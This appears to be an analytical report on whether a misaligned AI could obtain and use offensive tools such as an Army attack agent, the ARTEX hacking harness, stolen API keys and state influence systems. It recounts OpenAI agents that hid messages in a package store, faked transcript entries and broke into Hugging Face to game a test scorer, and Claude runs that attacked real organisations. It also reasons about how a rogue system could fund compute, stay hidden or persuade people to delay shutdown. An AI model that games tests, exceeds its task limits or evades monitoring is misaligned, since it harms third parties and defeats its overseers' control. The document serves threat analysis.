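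The supervision is also meant to be temporary. Eubank wants to loosen the restrictions step by step as agents prove themselves, so a misaligned agent that behaved well under observation would be given more freedom, just as a reliable one would. In April he told reporters that if AI only assisted people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe" (Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026)). The pace has already changed since an earlier plan, described in the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, which aimed for semi-autonomous agents by 2033.

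The War on the Rocks commentary *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* suggests that commanders should learn to trust agents by observing how they perform when cut off from command. Such a trial would be more informative than daily checks if someone records everything the agent does while it believes it is alone. ECHOTRIBBLE reports sparsely and deletes itself, which would make this recording difficult unless the Army builds a test version that keeps its records.

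### The four questions for an attack agent

Copies of an ECHOTRIBBLE agent on enemy devices should not last long if they delete themselves as planned. The master copy would last as long as the Army or its contractor kept it. Any exploits stored with it would go out of date, but a capable model could look for new ones.

A misaligned system could steal the agent from the Army or the contractor. A contractor's manager can also sell its exploits, as Peter Williams did. The system could also recover a copy from a network the Army had attacked, and each new copy gives the victim, or an AI system guarding the victim's network, another chance to capture one. The agent might also be misaligned itself, in which case no theft would be necessary. Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that AI systems had already knowingly attacked systems that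 were not their targets.

Coruna needed people to run it, but an agent built to work alone would not. An AI system that stole one would have to replace the Army's triggers with its own and get past any locks. The stolen copy might contain only a small model with limited skill, because the Army wants the agents to be light.

A misaligned AI that can already hack well would gain little from the agent's hacking skill, and it could use a public framework such as ARTEX. It would gain more from code that hides and spreads across different kinds of devices, if the Army gets that code to work. The Army's own agent would gain the most if it were misaligned, because it would start inside a foreign network with orders to stay hidden, copy itself and report as little as possible.

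## ARTEX, a public hacking framework that any model can drive

Anyone can download an attack harness, so a misaligned system would not have to steal one from an army. ARTEX is an open-source harness for penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. By November, spies and criminals were using it against organisations without their permission.

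ARTEX is only a partial example of an offensive capability built for conflict. Companies pay for penetration tests because attackers exist, but the developer says the tool was meant only for authorised testing. State hacking groups adopted it after it became public.

### How ARTEX divides an intrusion

ARTEX has no AI model of its own. An operator connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, then names the targets and states a goal in ordinary language. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」*, a Japanese summary of an analysis that Microsoft published on 25 November, describes how the system works from there. One model breaks the goal into objectives that the software can check. A planner agent reads what the system has learned so far and issues a short instruction. A worker agent carries it out with existing hacking tools and records the result, and the planner chooses the next step. When the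 work ends, another agent writes a report. The operator can watch on a web console and step in.

Because the models are interchangeable, safeguards on any one of them have limited effect. If a company blocks an operator's account, the operator can switch to a competitor's model or to an open model with its safeguards removed. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that no single provider's controls limit the tool and no single company sees all its activity.

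The FBI reported in an alert on 13 November that attackers mostly choose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, one reason the FBI gave was the models' "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Stricter models also have trouble telling attackers from legitimate testers, since a thief and a hired tester can send the same request.

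### Who uses it, and with what success

Microsoft has named six groups that use ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). They include Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into American telephone companies, and two North Korean groups. Another, Storm-3358, is probably a criminal group in Cambodia. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police have arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records.

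IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that the FBI's alert names no government department that attackers are known to have breached with the tool. A reported link to a November breach of a system shared by US intelligence agencies remains unconfirmed.

The figure most often repeated in news reports is that some intrusions went from first targeting to administrator access in under three hours. It seems to come from a single source, Microsoft's October report on Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The FBI repeated it, but Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* points out that the FBI's alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents. Microsoft has since described a faster case, in which an agent was taking data from a victim's online key store five minutes after it began searching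 GitHub for exposed login secrets.

These times are from successful attempts, but most attempts failed. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* reports that between 10 and 14 October the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts and failed more than 151,000 times, or about 460 times per account. It also used its break-in at ConnectWise, a company that sells software and backup services, to attempt sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations. Some reports counted all of these as breaches, but the security company Huntress found at least 162 compromised, about 7% of the total. That is still a large number of victims, and an automated attacker can make many failed attempts with little effort.

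ARTEX is conspicuous. By default it does nothing to hide its activity, and its agents send bursts of varied requests faster than any person could. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it expects later ones to be quieter. Microsoft reports good results from decoys, including false evidence of success that leads an agent to stop. Unlike ARTEX, the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE is meant to be stealthy.

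### Copies and exposed consoles

Autumn-27 removed the original code from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other developers had already copied it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, the security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants by 24 November and saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply a month after the removal. Attackers have used one variant, AntiFox, to search Amazon's cloud customers for passwords. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, now claims to own ARTEX and sells a commercial version. Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks.

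Many users leave their consoles reachable from the internet, so researchers can roughly count them. The security firm Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted a console, of which 1,608 were publicly accessible in early November, according to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*. At about the same time, Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,465 machines and estimated that they represented only 815 separate installations, some of which might belong to legitimate researchers, as Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* reports. About a tenth of the machines also ran another common attack tool. The number of attackers using ARTEX could be well below these figures, or well above them, since neither count includes consoles behind a firewall.

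Careless operators also leave their systems open to others. Check Point's researchers got into the databases of ten misconfigured installations. Censys found 32 open directories on ARTEX machines, some of them containing exploits, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*. An AI system could look for the same mistakes and take what other attackers had collected, as Turla did with the Iranians' back doors. On one exposed server, which ran a different tool, Google found more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services.

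### Stolen keys that paid for the search for more

Each step an agent takes costs money, because language models run on expensive processors. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's analysts call the cost of good models and computing "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI. Customers of commercial models usually connect through an API key, a secret code that lets a program use the service. The provider bills the key's owner, so an attacker who uses someone else's key avoids that cost.

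Amazon discovered an operation built on such theft. CJ Moses reports on the security blog of Amazon's cloud business that the company's decoy sensors captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The decoys imitated services that companies use to reach language models. A model keeps no memory between requests, so a harness has to include an agent's notes in each one. The agents therefore sent Amazon records of their campaigns.

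In the most prominent campaign, the agents looked for poorly protected AI applications, copied their API keys and tested them. They added the working keys to a shared pool, which supplied the computing they used to find more. Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation". ARTEX is well suited to this kind of campaign because it can switch automatically to another key when one reaches its limit.

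Whether such an operation can sustain itself depends on two quantities. Let v be the value of the computing a stolen key provides before its owner cancels it, and c the cost of the computing needed to find one working key. Each key then pays for

R = v / c

new ones. The supply grows if R is greater than 1 and runs out if R stays below 1. If a key yields $200 of computing and a new one costs $50 to find, R is 4. If a spending limit stops each key at $20, R falls to 0.4. These figures are invented, and Amazon's public account gives neither quantity. It also could not verify what the agents claimed to have done outside its decoys, so the keys may not have covered the whole cost.

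Other thefts suggest that v can be very high. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who supplied keys to Jet Night, a service that resells access to AI models. The thief made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. But anyone who depends on stolen keys has to keep finding new ones, because victims cancel them when they discover the theft. This is probably why Jet Night has announced several outages.

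A misaligned system without a sponsor would have the same problem. Like Dubber and Lazar's escaped agent, any system whose developer had cut it off would need processors that somebody pays for. It could try to earn money, but stealing keys would be quicker and would not require a bank account.

However, stolen API keys would have a serious limitation because they only give access to the provider's models. A system based on a commercial model could use a key to start another copy of that model and give it the first copy's notes. A system whose model no company sells would have to get control of processors to run another copy, for instance by renting them through a stolen cloud account. Whoever runs an AI service can also read what customers send it. The ARTEX agents revealed their activities to Amazon this way, and a misaligned system that used other people's AI services would take the same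 risk.

People still ran the operation that Amazon found. They told the agents to work through a fixed sequence of countries and to prefer companies' live sites to personal projects. They also ruled out government domains and targets in mainland China, apparently to avoid trouble with the authorities. Amazon has moderate confidence that the operators belonged to several groups linked to China. The agents did much of the work, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they stole keys for purposes of their own. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July without instruction are better evidence on whether a model would start an attack itself.

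### Could a capable model write its own harness?

Microsoft's analysts say ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques". It coordinates tools that penetration testers already had, so a model that programs well might build a substitute. If so, the public release of ARTEX would add little to the danger from a capable misaligned system.

Several cases support this view. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker using a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions took less than six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys. ARTEX also has several public rivals, and Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) reports that some attackers are experimenting with their own harnesses. One of these, exploit_agent, compares the code of web applications before and after a patch to look for the flaw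 that the patch fixes, then writes and runs an exploit. Google's analysts said this was the first time they had seen attackers automate that work with no human involved, although a person had evidently set the system up. In September they had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline. By November they expected sophisticated ones within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

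A system able to build its own harness might also prefer that to using ARTEX, because Google has written detection rules for ARTEX and some copies send identifying text in their web requests. A private harness would avoid both, though rapid bursts of traffic would still reveal it.

However, Salt Typhoon adopted ARTEX even though it could surely have written its own harness, or had a model write one, which is evidence that a public framework is useful even to capable attackers. Presumably ARTEX saved time because it was already tested, and made attacks harder to trace to one group because hundreds of others also use it. Building a framework can also be risky. When another Chinese espionage group tried to design a similar one with Gemini, Google's AI model, Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. A misaligned model that wrote attack software on its developer's computers might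 also attract attention.

ARTEX probably helps most when a model can follow short instructions but loses track of a long operation. The popularity of cheap DeepSeek models is consistent with this, although price alone could explain it. Testing the idea would require running the same model against the same networks with and without ARTEX. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could not make that comparison because they were investigating real attacks.

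### The four questions for a public harness

ARTEX should stay useful for longer than a collection of exploits. Its methods are general, and an operator can connect a newer model to an existing copy, so the framework can improve without anyone rewriting it. Defenders will get better at recognising the common versions, but people are already producing new ones.

Any AI system with open internet access could download a copy of ARTEX. Developers can restrict that access, and a model that downloaded a well-known attack tool without being asked would be easy to notice if its activity were monitored. The download would look less suspicious if the system already did security work.

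ARTEX should be easy for a model to use, since the operator mainly has to describe a goal in words. The model would still need computing power and a way to disguise the origin of its traffic. Because its attacks are conspicuous, ARTEX might suit a model trying to obtain many weakly protected machines or API keys within a few hours, if later discovery did not matter, but it would be a poor choice for one trying to stay hidden. It would also be a poor choice against well-defended targets, because ARTEX and its rivals mainly exploit simple flaws and neglected systems.

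ARTEX might save a capable AI system a few hours of programming. The system could gain more from the consoles and servers that careless operators leave exposed, because the keys and passwords stored there took other people time and computing power to collect.

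## The Hugging Face breach and what unauthorised AI agents used

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to cheat on a test. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, whereas people chose the targets of the ARTEX attacks.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of the three work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

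### A test that some agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working exploit. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a "flag", from the target machine. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that block attacks in its public products. The agents worked in sandboxes, computer environments meant to be cut off from the internet and each other.

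Some of the tasks are probably impossible, because the flaw does not allow the attack. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages, where they wrote messages as folder names. By 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of these agents to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

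Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used exposed login tokens and newly discovered flaws to take control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and download private data and code.

The agents already had the flags, since within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report says they were looking for solutions. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour classified the main motive as learning about the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check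 these classifications closely, and the two motives overlap.

OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents feared. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

### From breach to attribution

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of the earlier warnings it had. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package store, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July.

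Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company blamed an autonomous AI agent system but could not name the model, although it later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

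On 19 July, OpenAI staff traced an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems to the ExploitGym agents. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had seen the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role in the breach on 21 July.

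Attribution took nine days from the start of the breach, even though the agents' operator cooperated and had the rest of the evidence in its own files. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### What the agents were given, found and made

The agents' resources came from three places.

| Origin | What the agents used |
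|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training in persistence and teamwork; hacking tasks; a command line, programming tools and a package store; long working time; no blocking classifiers |
| Other people's mistakes and public services | Login tokens for Hugging Face and another company; an online application that let anyone run code; ordinary web tools |
| The agents themselves | Exploits for unknown flaws; a program for controlling hacked machines; the message board; tools for faking entries in their own transcripts |

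The agents largely worked out for themselves how to attack Hugging Face. Neither investigation describes them using a tool that a state or a criminal group had built. The login tokens came from ordinary leaks, and one agent found 14 of them in a public dataset on Hugging Face.

The online application is a closer match for a reused offensive asset, because it ran CyberGym, another test of hacking skill, and the agents used it as a base for a real attack. It belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code on it.

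Two events inside OpenAI's network on 19 July come closer still, although neither contributed to the Hugging Face breach. In one, agents noticed that their machine had a recently published flaw, downloaded an exploit for it and adapted the exploit until it worked. In the other, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator control using keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, so one AI system reused an attack capability left by another.

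The message board had become a small stockpile of credentials, exploits and instructions that any agent could use. Sharing also made rare discoveries much more important. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way onto the internet. Among 10,000 agents working separately, about ten would get out. If those ten post the method where the others can read it, the others can use it without having to discover it themselves.

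### Attacks in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests with it.

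The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. They reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It eventually recognised that the company was real but did not stop. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

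Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In the tests that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August, about 8% of runs included unsanctioned actions, 19 in all. But those agents had internet access by design, and the institute counted lesser actions as well as successful break-ins, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much more dangerous one company's models are than another's.

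The institute's September test gives a better comparison because it tried two models in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. These were supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software the victim will later install. The newer model attacked more than four times as often, which could reflect greater skill, a greater tendency to ignore limits, or both. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the newest model was the one that stopped, although Anthropic warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

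### Overreach and hostile aims

OpenAI calls its agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure, because its models mostly believed they were in a simulation and it saw none of them pursue a goal of their own.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had less excuse. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended flaw, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They were misaligned in that they pursued a passing score by means their developers had ruled out. Overreaching to complete a task differs from wanting to harm people or to gain power permanently.

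Some of their behaviour fits the milder description. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent asked on the message board whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The agents often planned to deceive the automated scorer but rarely reasoned about deceiving people.

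However, the overreach extended beyond a single task. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with more working time, so the project could outlast the agents that began it. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

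Training had also strengthened the tendency. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training and found that agents had been rewarded for cheating and for breaking out of the limits of their tasks. Both behaviours became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. A trained habit of looking for ways around obstacles carries over to the next task, even though an agent's aim of passing a particular test may end with that test.

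The evidence about motives has limits. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although agents based on the same model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

An AI system can use a dangerous tool without having a hostile aim. The agents searched for login tokens, downloaded a published exploit and picked up stolen keys because each seemed useful. They might well have used a secret state exploit too, if they had come across one that could open the scorer. But they were looking for things that might help them pass a test, and nothing in either investigation suggests that they searched for weapons to keep for later. The incident is good evidence that an unauthorised agent will use ready-made capabilities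 within its reach, but weak evidence that one would search at length for an intelligence agency's stockpile.

### The four questions for what the agents used

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, two days after they broke in. The keys left in OpenAI's package store lasted longer because nobody had yet found and cancelled them. OpenAI reported the package store's flaws to its maker, JFrog, and helped test the patches, so other companies' copies of the software also became harder to attack. The models' skill is more durable than the access or the flaws. OpenAI has stopped running the main model but has kept copies in restricted storage.

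The agents' most important capability was part of the models themselves, and the login tokens were on the open internet, so the agents did not need access to a guarded store of offensive tools. In OpenAI's later experiments, the safeguards in its public products (their instructions and harness) reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. These results are preliminary and come from a repeat of the same kind of test, and a state customer may use a model without those safeguards.

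This case gives much stronger evidence than the earlier ones that AI agents can, without human direction, use what they obtain. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator control over several. The group also kept working when individual agents stopped. But OpenAI was paying for the computing, so the incident did not test whether the agents could get their own processors and money.

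The leaked tokens saved the agents some work by letting them upload files to Hugging Face without first breaking into an account. Once inside, they found new flaws and wrote their own tools. Anthropic's models needed even less help, because weak passwords were enough. A system with these abilities can attack an ordinary company without a state's exploits, though it might still need them against a well-defended target.

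## GoLaxy, the Pravda network and the use of influence systems for AI persuasion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly targeted computers rather than people. A misaligned system that tried to influence people might look for the tools states have built for that purpose, such as fake accounts, files on their targets and websites that spread a message.

Researchers have documented two influence systems in unusual detail. GoLaxy is a Chinese company whose leaked documents describe fake social media users run by AI. The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Russian websites that seems to publish more for chatbots than for people.

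### GoLaxy's profiles and personas

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how Goldstein studied them with Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin. The two later put the pages online in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

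The state-controlled Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports on an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. According to the article, GoLaxy's clients include a military unit that oversees psychological operations against Taiwan. The company's main product, GoPro, tracks political debate online, identifies influential people, generates text for particular audiences and publishes it through hundreds of fake accounts controlled from one dashboard.

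The profiles are the best-documented part of GoLaxy's system. The company claims to have searched 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts to find about 3,000 key people. Its Taiwan database holds 170 files on politicians and about 23 million household registration records. It also claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, though the documents don't show how detailed those profiles are. Former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no GoLaxy campaign in the United States.

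Goldstein and Benson's essay on the documents, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), describes how the fake users, or personas, are meant to work. GoPro collects what a person posts and estimates their values and weak points. A persona then replies in a matching tone and adapts to the person's responses. But the documents contain no example of such a conversation, and The New York Times could not tell whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically.

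GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, and denied doing any work on Hong Kong or elections. It described itself as an independent business that mainly uses public data. After reporters contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website.

Goldstein and Benson call this kind of propaganda "operational". Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, examines the leak alongside Chinese procurement records and company websites and is more cautious. She finds that most systems in the industry still depend on human operators and that fully autonomous ones seem to be mostly in testing. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four social media accounts to GoLaxy. Some of the documents also appear to be a sales pitch to the Academy's leaders, which would have given the company a reason to exaggerate.

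### The Pravda network's articles for machines

The Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators on sites that look independent, relying heavily on machine translation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the network has targeted more than eighty countries and regions. According to The Decoder, the French agency Viginum traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

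Estimates of the Pravda network's output vary. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that about 150 sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Pulse Z cites a different research group's figures of about 6,000 a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025.

Few people visit the sites, which are awkward to use and repeatedly carry the same articles. Researchers infer from this that the intended readers are programs. A chatbot can take in a web page if its developer includes the page in the training data, or if the chatbot finds the page when it searches the web to answer a question. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, named the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models that run chatbots. Its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks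 flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent", because nobody has published orders from the network's operators.

Researchers disagree about how often the tactic succeeds. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The peer-reviewed audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers as repeating a false claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. The audit's researchers put each of 13 questions to four chatbots four times in each of two cities, collecting 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

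All 34 citations appeared in answers to ten very specific questions, and about 11% of the answers to those questions contained one. The researchers conclude that the cause was "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. That explains how a Pravda article reaches an answer, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story that no reliable source has covered yet. The audit was small, used only English and took place on a single day. Its citations show what the chatbots found by searching, but little about what the models learned in training.

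### The parts of an influence system

An influence system needs money, accounts that look established, knowledge of its audience, ways to reach that audience, and effective messages. A language model can supply some of these immediately.

| Part | What a model can produce at once | What takes time or partners |
|---|---|---|
| Aged accounts | Names, biographies, posts | A history, followers, phone numbers, devices |
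| Audience profiles | Summaries of public posts | Private records |
| Distribution channels | Websites, translations | Readers, links from trusted sites |
| Money | Almost nothing | Income or a sponsor |
| Tested messages | Drafts in any language | Reactions from real people |

GoLaxy's bottleneck is accounts, which need devices that a better language model would not provide. Platforms look for groups of accounts that behave alike, so GoLaxy gives each persona its own device, a stable internet address and a consistent time zone. Ohlberg reports that the company has still struggled to create personas on Facebook and has been short of money.

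An influence channel can become more useful over time, as the Pravda network has. Wikipedia contributors have cited its sites as sources, so readers and chatbots can find its claims on pages that people trust. A new website with the same text would not have those citations.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

Two sets of experiments measured how well AI models persuade people. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. The researchers compared participants with a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

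A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points more than the control. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, but about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

Persuasion rose by only 0.43 points when the researchers told a model about a participant's views and background, or trained it on such data. This casts doubt on how much GoLaxy's profiles would help it persuade people, although they could still help it choose whom to approach.

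Records of earlier conversations were more useful. The researchers used 56,283 of them to train a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. A company that had tested messages on real people could therefore hold a valuable file that a thief could copy in seconds.

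The later experiments compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The table gives effects in points on the same 0 to 100 scale.

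| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

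The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers forced it to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but all of them had agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas a stranger on social media can ignore the first message. By September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

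### Why reach is not effect

A simple calculation shows how much this matters for a mass campaign. If a share p of a population holds one such conversation and each person's opinion stays d points from where it was, the average opinion moves by

M = p × d.

If 1% of people agree to talk, the lasting effect of 1.9 points moves the population average by 0.019 points. Moving it by one point would take long conversations with more than half the population. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested that.

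Real campaigns have had similar trouble. Eady and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2023) studied the Russian accounts that posted on Twitter before the 2016 US election. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the study as finding that 1% of users saw 70% of the accounts' posts, and that exposure had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. It adds that the Russians also wanted to spread distrust, which measuring opinions and turnout might miss. The study is strong evidence against judging a campaign by how many people saw it, but the accounts were run by people who did not hold long, tailored conversations with users.

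GoLaxy's record is no more impressive. During China's Covid lockdowns, it used fake Facebook accounts to promote Elon Musk's praise of the government's policy, apparently with little effect. "Information operations are harder than they sound," James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese campaigns, told The New York Times.

### What the "AI swarms" article predicts

Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to remove some of these limits. Their 2026 *Science* article defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, coordinate, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human oversight.

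Schroeder and colleagues treat it as established that AI models have shifted people's beliefs in laboratory settings and that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also predict what swarms would do to democracy. Thousands of personas might create a false impression of majority agreement, run millions of small tests to find the best message, or harass critics until they withdraw from public life. Schroeder and colleagues call these predictions "conditional claims" and expect the outcome to depend on how platforms respond.

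GoLaxy's documents describe several features of a swarm, but Ohlberg's findings suggest that the company still lacks the autonomy of a swarm. The article predicts that a swarm's members will imitate people better, but it does not otherwise explain how a swarm would get enough accounts past the checks that limit GoLaxy.

### What a misaligned system would want

A misaligned system might use persuasion to delay a decision to switch it off, gain access to something, find allies or divide its opponents. It may have little need to change a nation's average opinion.

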